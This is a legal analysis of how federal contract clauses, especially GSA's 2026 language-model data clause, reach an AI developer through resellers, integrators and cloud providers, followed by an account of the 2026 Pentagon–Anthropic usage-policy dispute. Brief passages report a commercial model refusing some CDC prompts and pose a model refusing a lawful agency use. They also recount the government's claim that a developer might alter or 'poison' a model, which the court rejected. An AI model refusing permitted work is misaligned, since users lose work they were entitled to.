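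It exempts subcontracts for commercially available off-the-shelf items, which are products that a company sells in quantity to the public and offers to the government unmodified. A copy of a model that D licenses and C runs might qualify. The exemption is harder to claim if D runs the model for customers. In the 2023 rulemaking, a commenter asked the Department of Defense to extend the exemption to services that install and maintain off-the-shelf products. The department replied that a subcontract for such services is for commercial services, not off-the-shelf items. By the same reasoning, access to a model on D's servers is probably also a service.

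(The overhaul keeps the safeguarding rules but moves them to a new part of the FAR, and its list of commercial flowdowns doesn't name them. An agency using the new text apparently can't require basic safeguarding of a commercial supplier at all, which is odd if the supplier is handling the agency's information.)

The ban on certain Chinese telecommunications equipment, clause 52.204-25, comes from a 2018 law that covers Huawei, ZTE and a few other companies. It forbids contractors from supplying the equipment to the government, and it forbids agencies from contracting with companies that use the equipment in their own operations. Only the ban on supplying the equipment flows down, so it restricts only what a supplier provides under the contract. D could have a Huawei router in its office without breaking the clause it received from C, but R could lose its contract over the same router in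 its own office. The clause flows down to "other contractual instruments" as well as subcontracts, so D might have to accept it even if its licence isn't a subcontract.

Clause 52.204-30 enforces supply-chain exclusion orders, which bar a named product or company from federal purchases. The prime contractor must not supply or use anything an order covers, and it must check for new orders at least every three months. Suppliers further down are bound by the same prohibition but don't have to make these regular checks. R, I and C would have to stop using D's model for A's work if the government issued an order against it. D would lose that business even if it wasn't a subcontractor and had made no promises to anyone. However, an exclusion order can't require D to run a test.

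Some companies apply federal clauses to their suppliers without first working out which agreements are subcontracts. Continental Electronics' *CEC Supplement U.S. Government Contract Flowdowns* (2025) applies the telecommunications and exclusion-order clauses to "All Agreements" with the company's suppliers, but applies basic safeguarding only where the supplier's systems may hold or transmit federal contract information. One manufacturer's form doesn't establish the law, but covering all agreements is a sensible way to avoid disputes over which ones are subcontracts.

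The overhaul puts security bans of this kind in one clause, 52.240-91, which is on the list above. The Department of Defense (2026) has issued its own version of the new security rules, so the wording can differ between military and civilian orders.

### When D licenses the model to C

Suppose D licensed the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to C under a commercial agreement long before A placed its order. No court or board appears to have decided whether a standing licence like this is "for performance" of a later government contract.

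The best argument that D is a subcontractor is that its model does the work A is paying for, which is reading the documents. The FAR definitions don't require D to have heard of A, and a licence can cover future customers without naming them. I's part of the order also depends on C providing the model.

D would answer that it signed the licence to supply C's whole business and would have accepted the same terms if A had never existed. If being necessary to the work were enough, the company that sold C its chips might be a subcontractor. It is also doubtful that C is a subcontractor, because I buys computing from C through an ordinary cloud account. If C isn't one, D is not supplying a subcontractor.

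D has the better argument under the general definition, and an even stronger one in defence purchasing, because the rewritten exclusion describes D's licence almost exactly. For a civilian order, D would first have to persuade a court that a model is a "commodity". The affiliate definition in 52.244-6 matters only if C and D belong to the same group. If they do, A can argue that the transfer of the model is a subcontract, though D can still reply that the transfer was not for A's order.

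### When D runs the model itself

If the developer serves the model from its own computers and the integrator's product sends requests to it directly, the cloud provider is no longer involved. The integrator is now the developer's customer, and the developer's servers process the text each time an official uploads a file. This gives the agency a better argument that the developer is a subcontractor than it had under the licence, because the developer carries out part of the service while the agency's order is running.

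On the other hand, D may offer I the same standard terms it offers any other business, without knowing which requests come from a federal agency. The law firm Fox Rothschild notes that a contractor is typically responsible for its subcontractors but not for independent third parties. It was warning clients about an early draft of GSA's clause, which would have made them responsible for AI suppliers whose only connection to the contract was a standard platform agreement. The draft described such suppliers as companies that "may or may not be subcontractors", so GSA evidently didn't think the general rules settled the question.

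How the integrator (I) sets up its account could decide whether the developer (D) is a subcontractor. If the integrator sends every customer's requests through one account and treats the bill as overhead, it is hard to connect the developer's service with the order from the agency (A). If the integrator opens an account for the agency alone and charges it for each request, the service is easy to trace to the contract. Under the general definition, the separate account is good evidence that the integrator is buying the service for the agency's order. The affiliate definition again makes no difference unless the integrator and developer belong to the same group.

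The effect of the separate account under the defence exclusion is less clear. A could argue that the service is "identifiable" because the billing records connect it to the order. D could argue that its agreement with I mentions no particular contract and that the model serves many customers. During the Pentagon's rulemaking, one company suggested that the test should follow a contractor's disclosed or otherwise established business practices, but the department deferred the issue. No court or board seems to have settled the question for metered online services. For now, D's status might depend on a bookkeeping decision at I that D never learns about.

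### When D builds a version for the contract

The argument for subcontractor status is strongest if D makes a version of its model only for A's order, for example one that will summarise reports about weapons that the public version refuses to summarise. Because D does this work for the government contract and the result is identifiable with that contract, the defence exclusion shouldn't apply. The general definition also fits well, and A doesn't need to rely on the affiliate definition.

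D could still argue that it delivers the version to C and that C isn't a subcontractor. This argument seems weak, because the definition includes firms that supply something "for" a prime contractor as well as "to" one, and C's work in hosting a model made for A is hard to separate from A's order. D has a stronger argument if it offers the version to any agency that wants it, as Anthropic did with its Claude models for national-security customers. A version built for a whole class of customers begins to look like a standing product again, even if all of those customers are in government.

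But if D is a subcontractor, A still has to ask whether the special version is commercial, because the ban on requiring unlisted clauses protects only suppliers of commercial products and services. Under the FAR, a product with minor modifications made to meet government requirements is still commercial, as long as they don't significantly alter its non-governmental function. Further training to make a model refuse less might count as minor, but training a new model on classified documents probably wouldn't. No court or board appears to have decided what counts as a minor modification to a language model.

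In defence purchasing, the U.S. Code's *Treatment of certain products and services as commercial products and commercial services* also lets agencies treat products and services from "nontraditional" defence contractors as commercial. Nontraditional contractors are roughly those that haven't recently held contracts under the full federal cost-accounting standards, and some AI developers probably qualify. The Pentagon could buy a custom model quickly this way, and in doing so give up its ability to require the developer to accept a safety clause.

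## How far does GSA's 2026 language-model clause reach the developer?

GSA's clause puts duties on a model's developer only if the developer handles the government's data. When a cloud provider hosts the model and the developer never sees what officials type into it, the clause most likely requires nothing of the developer. GSA's two earlier drafts covered developers whether or not they saw any data. The clause is mainly about data, and even a developer it covers doesn't have to test a model for dangerous capabilities or follow a safety framework.

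The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, is part of GSA's supplement to the FAR. GSA circulated a first draft on 6 March 2026, published a revised one on 17 June and issued the current text on 28 September. The clause's central term is "Government Data", which roughly means what the government submits to a model and what the model produces for it, with some exclusions. In the document-review example, Government Data would be the files Agency A's officials upload and the answers they get back.

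### The March draft

GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), used one broad term, "Service Provider", for the companies behind the prime contractor. It covered any entity that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system" without being a party to the contract. Integrator I, Cloud Provider C and Developer D would all have been service providers, whether or not D's licence was a subcontract.

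Much of the draft addressed service providers directly. For example, it required the "Contractor and Service Provider" to keep Government Data separate from other customers' data and delete it when the contract ended. But D would not have signed that contract, and the draft had no flowdown clause to put these requirements into a contract that D did sign. Instead, a short paragraph made the contractor "responsible for the Service Provider's adherence to this clause".

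Reseller R would therefore have guaranteed D's conduct. If D had trained a new model on A's documents, R would have broken its contract even if it had done everything it could to prevent this. Whether D had any obligations would have depended on what R, I and C had negotiated. A and R could have agreed to change the data-handling paragraphs for a particular order, but not the paragraph that made R responsible for D's conduct.

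The draft also required the contractor to assign rights it might not have. If a service provider acquired intellectual property in Government Data, or in improvements to it, the contractor "hereby assigns and transfers all such rights to the Government". But a reseller acting as the contractor can't transfer rights that belong to the developer. The draft's rule that the clause prevails over a service provider's own policies has a similar limit, because it determines what the reseller owes the agency but doesn't change the developer's licence with the cloud provider.

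### The June draft

GSA published the second draft for comment. GSA's *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) left open whether a deviation or formal rulemaking would follow. The draft's new title, "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems", fit its narrower contents.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that GSA replaced the service provider with four roles: LLM Developer, LLM System Operator, LLM System Integrator and LLM Service Provider. Each role had its own supplementary clause, with duties suited to that role. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, say these requirements flow down through the entire supply chain,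 including to companies that may not be parties to the prime contract.

In the example, D is plainly the LLM Developer and I is the integrator. C is presumably the operator, though a large cloud provider might also fit the service-provider role. The developer's clause would have had to pass from R to I, from I to C and from C to D, and C would have had to renegotiate its licence with D. The June draft improved on the March draft by specifying which promise these companies had to get from D, but D still had to agree. Jenner & Block noted that some providers might have no contract with the prime contractor, or might not know that they were supporting a federal contract.

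The June draft also required companies in all four roles to sign an attestation, a statement that they meet a specified requirement, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). The attestation could have mattered more to the agency than the flowdown, because a knowingly false one might have exposed the developer to a suit under the False Claims Act.

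### The issued clause

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation in a memo signed by its senior procurement executive, Jeffrey Koses, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026). Several law firms call this the "final" clause, which is a little misleading. FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* explains that a deviation is essentially policy until GSA rescinds it or makes it a regulation through formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment.

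The clause took effect on 19 October for new GSA solicitations, and contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. R's schedule contract is probably older than that. GSA periodically updates schedule contracts in bulk, and it planned to add the clause in an update called Refresh 34, scheduled for 6 November. By late November, no news coverage seemed to show whether GSA had met that date or had begun formal rulemaking. A's orders under R's contract may therefore lack the clause until that contract changes.

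The clause applies only to GSA's own procurements. It can cover a defence agency that buys through a GSA schedule, but not a contract that the Pentagon signs itself, such as the Maven contract with Palantir.

Even in a GSA contract, the clause applies only if the language model is a "material feature" of what the government is buying and Government Data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. A's document-review product easily qualifies. If A had instead bought a case-tracking system with a minor button for summarising notes, the model might be incidental. The clause is "self-deleting", so it would then drop out of the contract by its own terms, and neither D nor anyone else would have duties under it.

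GSA removed the definitions of the four roles and added a definition of "Subcontractor". According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), a subcontractor is any supplier, distributor, vendor or firm that both provides goods or services "in connection with the contract", either directly to the prime contractor or to a subcontractor, and "processes, transmits, or handles Government Data".

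The general FAR definition covers agreements "for performance" of a government contract, so D could argue that it had signed its licence for C's whole business. That argument is weaker under GSA's clause, because "in connection with" seems looser. But the clause also adds a requirement that a subcontractor handle data, which gives D a much simpler argument. D is not a subcontractor if C runs the model on its own servers and D never receives A's documents or the model's output.

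The definition is about the firm, so A could not show that D meets it just by replying that D's model processes the documents. A company that makes a word processor doesn't handle every letter its customers write.

A subcontractor must also do AI design, AI development, AI deployment, or operation and monitoring before the prime contractor has to flow the clause down to it. GSA took this list of tasks from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework. According to Mondaq (2026), flowdown is required to the extent that a subcontractor doing such work "collects, processes, stores, retains, trains on, fine-tunes on, or otherwise handles Government Data".

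C clearly meets this test, because it operates the model and the data passes through its servers. GSA's clause is therefore more certain to cover C than the general flowdown rules are, since under those rules C could say that it only sold I an ordinary cloud account. The test most likely covers I too, because its product sends each uploaded file to the model. D does more AI design and development than anyone else in the chain, but it has no duties without the data.

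| | 6 March draft | 17 June draft | Text issued 28 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered below the prime contractor | Any "Service Provider", subcontractor or not | Companies in four named roles | Subcontractors that handle Government Data while doing AI work |
| How the duties reach them | R answers for their conduct; no flowdown | A supplementary clause for each role | Flowdown of the clause |
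| D, if C hosts the model and D sees no data | Covered, through R's guarantee | Covered, as LLM Developer | Not covered |
| D, if it runs the model itself | Covered, through R's guarantee | Covered, as LLM Developer | Covered |

If D runs the model on its own servers, every file that A uploads passes through D's systems, D is a subcontractor, and the clause must flow down to D. Whether D has any duties can therefore depend on where the model runs, even though D trained and tested it the same way in either case.

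Mondaq points out that the issued text still mentions the four roles from the June draft without defining them, and that it is unclear whether GSA will issue new supplementary clauses. An agency could cite a leftover mention of the LLM Developer to argue that the issued text reaches D. This argument is weak because GSA deleted both the definition and the clause that would have set out D's obligations.

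The other complication could help the companies below R avoid the clause. The overhauled FAR bars agencies from requiring unlisted clauses in commercial subcontracts, and GSA's clause isn't listed. GSA presumably regards its deviation as permission to depart from that rule. But the issued clause overrides only commercial agreements and has an exception for "applicable law, regulation, or mandatory Government contract clauses". A supplier that didn't want the flowdown could argue that the FAR's ban is such a regulation. Nobody seems to have tested this argument yet.

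### Support access, abuse review and fine-tuning

D can start handling Government Data partway through a contract. Suppose the model starts misreading tables in scanned documents, and C asks D for help. If C sends D one of A's files so that D can reproduce the fault, D is handling Government Data while helping to operate the model, and the clause has to flow down to D.

The clause allows this kind of access. FedScoop reports that GSA extended access to companies that provide hosting, technical support, security, maintenance and similar services, "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. C would need the right terms in its agreement with D before sending the file. It could avoid the issue by reproducing the fault with a made-up table. It could also send D only error codes and processing times, because the issued text excludes "technical system-level generated information" from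 the model outputs it protects.

It is less certain whether usage records count as Government Data. GSA added a definition of "Government Usage Context", which covers records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. The March draft protected even technical data if it contained such context. If the issued clause does the same, a log showing that A's officials uploaded thousands of files about one company in a single night could be Government Data, even if the log contained no text from the files.

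Developers may also want to check whether customers are using a model for fraud or to plan attacks. If C forwards suspicious requests to D's reviewers, D becomes a subcontractor because it handles the text of those requests. If C runs D's detection software on its own servers and tells D only how often the software raised an alarm, D probably stays outside the clause.

This gives D a reason to look at as little government use as possible. MeriTalk adds that the clause generally requires Government Data to stay on agreed premises or on services with FedRAMP authorisation, unless the contracting officer consents in writing. That would make it even harder for C to send requests to D's staff. The restriction protects the government's data, but it may also discourage D, which knows the model best, from watching for misuse.

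Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data, looks like the clearest way for D to come under the clause, because the flowdown test mentions it by name. Suppose A wants the model to learn from its past reviews. The clause prohibits using Government Data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly authorises it, so A would first have to agree to that use in the contract. If D then did the training, it would need the flowdown because it would be handling the reviews while doing AI development.

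The government's exclusive rights in the fine-tuned model would also limit D. The clause treats a model customised for the government under the contract as a "Custom Development", which only the government may use, although D keeps its rights in the underlying model. Legal 500 notes that the contractor must delete the fine-tuned weights along with the data when the contract ends, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise. GSA seems to assume that weights can carry information about the documents used to train them. In that case, D might also be handling Government Data if C later sent it a copy of the tuned model to fix.

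But the developer doesn't have to do the fine-tuning. If the integrator uses a tuning service that runs on the cloud provider's computers, the integrator and cloud provider handle the reviews and the developer still sees nothing. The developer then has no duties under the clause, even though its model has changed, perhaps in ways that affect how it behaves. Even when the developer does the fine-tuning itself, its duties cover the reviews and the customised model, but not the tests it ran on the original model before release.

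### What the prime contractor has to show

Wiley lists flowdowns, subcontractor attestations and documented due diligence as the ways a contractor can demonstrate compliance. The reseller (R) would put the clause into its agreement with the integrator (I), which would need the same terms from the cloud provider (C). The integrator is probably too small a customer to negotiate with the cloud provider, but many other contractors will need the same terms for their own federal work, so the cloud provider has a good reason to write one standard addendum for all of them.

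C could also attest that it keeps Government Data separate and doesn't train models on it. R can support that attestation with existing evidence, such as C's FedRAMP materials, audit reports or certifications. Due diligence means that R investigates its subcontractors before choosing them, monitors them afterwards and keeps records of both. But R didn't choose C and may have had no say in I's decision to use it.

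It isn't clear what happens if C signs an attestation but refuses the flowdown. Wiley describes the flowdown as mandatory, so the safer reading is that attestations and due diligence support it rather than replace it. This may not matter much for C, which wants federal business. It would matter for D when D receives data, because D may be willing to publish a statement about its practices but not to change its licence.

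The standard for overseeing subcontractors also changed. FedScoop reports that contractors must now use "best efforts" to vet them, whereas the June draft required only "due diligence". A company that promises best efforts has to try seriously but doesn't guarantee success, and courts disagree about how far the duty goes beyond reasonable effort. Wiley, however, summarizes the duty as using best efforts "to conduct due diligence". Since due diligence is already a standard of effort, this wording leaves it unclear whether the duty is stricter. It could mean that R must investigate as thoroughly as it can, or that R is excused if it tries to investigate and a supplier won't answer.

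The larger change is to due diligence. The June draft required the contractor to investigate the model's developer, but the issued text requires it to investigate only subcontractors. The contractor therefore has no general duty to vet a developer that never sees the data.

R will still need information from D because it must, for example, find out and disclose whether anyone has modified the model at a foreign government's request, and report certain changes to the model. Legal 500 warns that contractors can be responsible for such requirements even when they don't control the model, and advises them to put information-sharing duties into their supplier agreements. If enough contractors do this, some duties may reach D through commercial pressure, although the clause doesn't require it. D could also publish the information without making any commitment.

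### Why GSA narrowed the clause

GSA hasn't published a detailed explanation of the changes and, according to FedScoop, said in its memo that it doesn't expect to post a line-by-line account of them. The likely reasons therefore have to be inferred from the comments. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that industry groups had asked for some of the changes.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, questioned whether the March draft was practical and enforceable. It warned that unnecessarily burdensome requirements could drive companies out of the government market, which would leave the government less secure. GSA rewrote the clause but received more than 75 comments over the summer, many of them critical.

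The software industry group BSA objected that the June draft failed to recognise that contractors cannot "flow up" requirements to developers. A flowdown clause works best when each company has some power over the next, as a car maker has over a firm that supplies its door handles. An integrator usually lacks that power, because the model's developer is much larger and sells on terms the integrator can accept or refuse but not change. In its August *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition similarly said that most of its members integrate or use models and can answer only for what they control.

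Open-weight models made the problem worse. Their developers publish the weights for anyone to download, so an integrator can use such a model without contacting the company that trained it. PSC (2026), another contractors' association, called the flowdown obligations for these developers unworkable. That seems right, since a developer has no particular reason to sign anything for a contractor it has never heard of.

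Nvidia proposed the principle closest to what GSA adopted. Its chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." Nvidia had an interest in this principle because it develops the Nemotron models that AWS offers to federal customers. The June draft could have made it responsible, as an LLM Developer, for models running on other companies' clouds.

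Palantir and Microsoft were also among the companies that objected to the June draft. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, FedScoop, 2026) emphasises their concerns about the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the rules on "unbiased AI principles", rather than flowdown. The final distribution of duties affects both companies directly, because Palantir is an integrator and Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models.

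Andrews' principle works well for protecting data. If D never receives A's documents, it can't leak them or train on them, and a promise not to do so adds very little. The principle also spares R from collecting signatures that wouldn't make anyone's data safer.

The case for covering D anyway is that some of what an agency cares about depends on how D made the model. D decides how to test a model before any official uploads a document, so a duty that begins when D receives government data comes too late to affect those tests. Even if C protects A's documents perfectly, the model it serves may never have been tested for dangerous capabilities.

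GSA accepted a version of this argument on foreign influence. The issued clause sets requirements for a model's origin, ownership and foreign control, which are facts about its developer, and R has to investigate some of them even if D never sees any data. GSA exempted fully open models, whose developers publish their code and training data as well as their weights, from the flow-down of these requirements, but not models whose developers publish only the weights. So GSA took account of who developed a model where it thought that mattered, and could in principle have done the same for safety testing.

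A clause that covers all of GSA's contracts also gives the government more bargaining power than one agency's order. D can easily ignore a request that R makes on behalf of A, but it would find it harder to ignore the same request from every company that sells its model through a GSA schedule, particularly if D's competitors had agreed. GSA could have addressed the problem of open-weight models with a narrower exception and kept the developer's clause for companies that license their models commercially.

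The contractors would answer that the federal market may still be too small to change how a developer works, and that R could not comply if D refused. This is a serious problem for the March draft, which made R liable for D's conduct even if D refused. It is less of a problem for a clause that requires R only to ask for D's agreement and report the answer. None of GSA's three texts used that approach for safety testing.

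### What the clause says about safety

The issued clause does mention safety, mostly in connection with a model that an agency is already using:

- The government may run automated assessments of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors" of its choosing.
- The contractor must report a material change that weakens the model's safety guardrails or behavioural constraints.
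- The government may suspend its use of the model at any time. The June draft had allowed suspension only until the contractor dealt with performance problems.
- The model must come with commercially reasonable means for people to oversee it, intervene and trace what it did. If it works through intermediate steps, it must make a summary of the recorded steps available.

None of these provisions requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities before release or to have a safety framework. The accounts of the issued clause by Wiley, Mondaq and Legal 500 mention no such requirement either. Nor did the March draft include one, although it demanded much more paperwork. It required system cards (the reports that developers publish about a model and its tests) or equivalent documents, but only as part of "existing commercial documentation", so a contractor could comply by handing over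 whatever D had already published. The only testing methods the draft specifically covered were those for detecting violations of the unbiased AI principles.

One sentence in the issued clause does concern model training. Under it, the contractor "must use reasonable efforts to design, train, and configure the LLM" to answer factual questions with accuracy and objectivity. In A's case the contractor is R, a reseller that has never trained a model and can't change D's. R's reasonable efforts might amount to choosing a product with a good reputation. If GSA added a requirement for dangerous-capability testing in the same form, R would have to make reasonable efforts to test a model whose weights it doesn't have.

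The right to assess the model is more useful to A because it doesn't depend on a promise from D. "Other factors" is broad enough to include whether the model helps with cyberattacks or weapons, so A could run its own tests on the product and stop using it if the results were alarming. A would need experts to design these tests, and an agency buying document-review software is unlikely to employ them. The tests would also come after D had released the model to everyone else.

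## Whose usage rules apply when a model arrives through a cloud provider or integrator?

A developer's usage policy, its rules on what customers may do with its model, binds whoever accepted it. When an agency buys through an intermediary, that is usually the company with the cloud account rather than the agency. If the agency's contract allows a use that the policy forbids, the agency can often proceed without breaching any agreement it made, but the developer may then cut off the agency's supplier. The Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic began over such a policy and led to a government-wide ban, and agencies were dropping Claude within hours.

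### Whose policy the customer accepts

Cloud providers have handled other companies' models in two ways. In the first, used on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud's Vertex AI, customers have generally had to accept the developer's own terms before using a model such as Claude. In 2025 Anthropic had separate commercial terms for each service, and both sets made its usage policy part of an agreement between Anthropic and the customer. The cloud providers also had their own acceptable-use rules, so a customer could lose access by breaking either the developer's rules or the provider's.

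Microsoft, by contrast, sold OpenAI's models as a Microsoft service, under its own product terms and code of conduct. The customer made its promises to Microsoft, so OpenAI had no direct promise to enforce. Providers often revise these terms, and the terms can differ between models in the same catalogue, so an agency has to check the current terms for the model it is ordering.

In the document-review example, Integrator I holds the account with Cloud Provider C, so Integrator I, not Agency A, accepts Developer D's policy. D's rules would bind A only if Integrator I repeated them in its product terms and Reseller R included those terms in A's order.

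Buying through a government cloud region doesn't by itself seem to change the developer's rules. A region like AWS's GovCloud determines where the model runs and how the provider secures it. A separate developer policy for government users matters more, such as the one Anthropic wrote for Claude Gov, its version of Claude for national-security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy that the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted by January 2026 was looser than the commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, the analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

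The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had no such arrangement in 2025. It was using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. Better contract terms alone would not have stopped the refusals, because they came from the model Anthropic supplied.

### How federal contracts treat a developer's policy

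The FAR's standard clause for commercial purchases, 52.212-4, ranks the documents in a contract to settle which one prevails in a conflict. In its long-standing text, the schedule of what the agency is buying comes first, attached licence agreements come fourth, and the specification, which describes the work in detail, comes ninth and last. So if the developer's usage policy is attached to the agency's order, it can outrank the agency's description of its intended use in the specification. An agency that cares about a particular use should write it into the schedule.

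The same clause makes a licence term unenforceable if it requires the government to cover a supplier's losses where federal law forbids officials to take on such a debt. This holds even if an employee clicks "I agree". The rule doesn't cover bans on certain uses.

GSA's supplement goes further for the contracts it covers. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken its licence must generally keep supplying the product while it pursues the dispute. Developers revise their usage policies, but the supplier can't make material changes to its terms without the contracting officer's agreement.

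GSA's language-model clause takes precedence over conflicting commercial agreements. The March draft paired this rule with a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and a ban on AI systems that refuse requests because of a company's "discretionary policies". The law firm Baker Botts said this reversed a decade of work by GSA to accommodate commercial software terms. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause* points out that developers build some safety mechanisms into a model during training, so a contractor can't easily remove them without changing how the model works.

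### D forbids a use that A's order allows

Suppose an agency's order with a reseller lets it use a document-review product for any lawful purpose. The agency loads several years of location records that it bought from a data broker, and asks the product to work out which people regularly meet. The agency's lawyers have concluded that this is legal. But the model developer's policy, which the integrator accepted when it opened its account, forbids customers from using the model to track people without their consent.

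Between the agency and the reseller, only the order matters. If the order doesn't include the developer's usage policy, the agency is free to use the model in ways the policy prohibits. If the reseller attached the policy as a licence, the agency wins if the order's schedule permits the use, but probably loses if only the specification does. GSA's clause would help the agency if the clause itself permitted the use, but would help less if the permission came from another part of the order.

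The integrator is still bound by what it promised the developer. The agency's use puts the integrator in breach of the developer's policy, even though nobody at the integrator has done anything. The developer can suspend the integrator's access, or ask the cloud provider to do so, and the agency's product then stops working. GSA's rule that a supplier must keep performing doesn't prevent this, because it governs the terms in the agency's order, and the developer's agreement with the integrator is outside that order.

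As when D breaks its safety framework, I is likely to bear the loss, because it accepted a restriction from D but sold a product without that restriction. It could have avoided the loss by excluding the forbidden use from its offer to R.

D may never find out, in which case A carries on and D's policy has no effect. Or the model may refuse to identify the people in the records. A would then have a contractual right to a use that the model won't perform. A could ask I to switch to another developer's model, as several agencies did when the government turned against Anthropic.

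### From "all lawful uses" to a deadline

Defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners since March 2025, and Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. The limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare were in place throughout, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the Pentagon had regarded these limits as a security risk.

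In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

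On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every Defense Department contract for AI services. Tillipman notes that the memo also set a 180-day deadline and required the department to use models free of policy constraints that might limit lawful military applications. She reads this as covering technical safeguards as well as contract terms.

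Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits. He argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He said that military decisions belonged to the department, and offered to help it switch suppliers if Anthropic was the wrong one.

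The Pentagon mainly argued that no company should hold a veto over lawful military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic had suggested in December that officials could call it in real time to request an exception to a limit. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a supplier about Claude's use in an operation. The government later argued that it could not trust Anthropic to keep its own judgments out of future versions of the model. Commanders have good reason to worry about software that might refuse an order, whatever the company intended.

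Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence. According to Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the act could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was dangerous and the other that it was indispensable.

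Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, though he gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to make the designation. He also said no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any commercial business with Anthropic.

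The Pentagon completed the formal paperwork on 3 March, under two statutes. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never reached an agreement.

### What the ban did to resellers, integrators and clouds

Agencies began removing Anthropic's products before the paperwork was done. On 27 February GSA told agencies that it was removing Anthropic's models from USAi, its shared platform, and the government's personnel office blocked access to Claude. According to Baker Botts, the government also removed the company from the Multiple Award Schedule. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP and strip them out as a sub". Part of the Energy Department told its teams to pause work that used Claude. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days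 to remove Anthropic's products and told them to put the restriction into all current and future contracts.

Companies between Anthropic and the agencies had to respond quickly to the ban. One partner, which had a multi-million-dollar annual contract with Anthropic, switched to another developer's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. This may be the change to the agency's chatbot, Elsa. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with questions about the ban. Trade associations told the court that their members faced terminated contracts and had no clear guidance on products that already contained work done with Claude.

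Read literally, Hegseth's post would have forced cloud providers to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. AWS and Google both sell Claude and work for the military. The ban on commercial activity would have covered their sales of Claude to hospitals and banks as well as to agencies. The government later conceded that no statute authorised this part of the order, though Hegseth never withdrew it. In the first weeks, Willkie could not rule out that the Pentagon would threaten to designate other companies that kept dealing with Anthropic.

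In court, the Justice Department described a much narrower designation, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* (Department of War is the administration's name for the Defense Department). Government lawyers said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor to a Pentagon prime contractor for a specific effort. They said it didn't cover contractors' other work or stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national-security system.

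This position concerned one statute and was taken during litigation, so it doesn't settle who is a subcontractor under the FAR. But it is awkward for an agency that wants to bind developers through flowdown clauses. A developer asked to accept a clause will argue that a general licence doesn't make it a subcontractor, just as it didn't make Anthropic one when the government wanted to exclude the company.

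### Two statutes and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the two designations on 9 March in separate courts, as the statutes required. On 26 March, the California court temporarily blocked the ban and the designation before it. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, that court's judges weighed a fairly limited financial risk to one company against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict.

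The California court's final ruling, on 27 August, was mostly in Anthropic's favour. It held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public statements, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. It also held that the Pentagon had misused section 3252 of title 10, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a national-security system, not a contract position that a company states openly.

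The government's account of the danger had also changed during the case. Michael first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during an operation. After Anthropic produced evidence that it couldn't access a model once the Pentagon had deployed it, the government instead cited the risk that Anthropic would "poison" a future version. The court saw no reason to suspect this. It noted that the official who wrote the risk assessment was also negotiating the contract, and that federal agencies were meanwhile discussing how to use Mythos, Anthropic's newer model.

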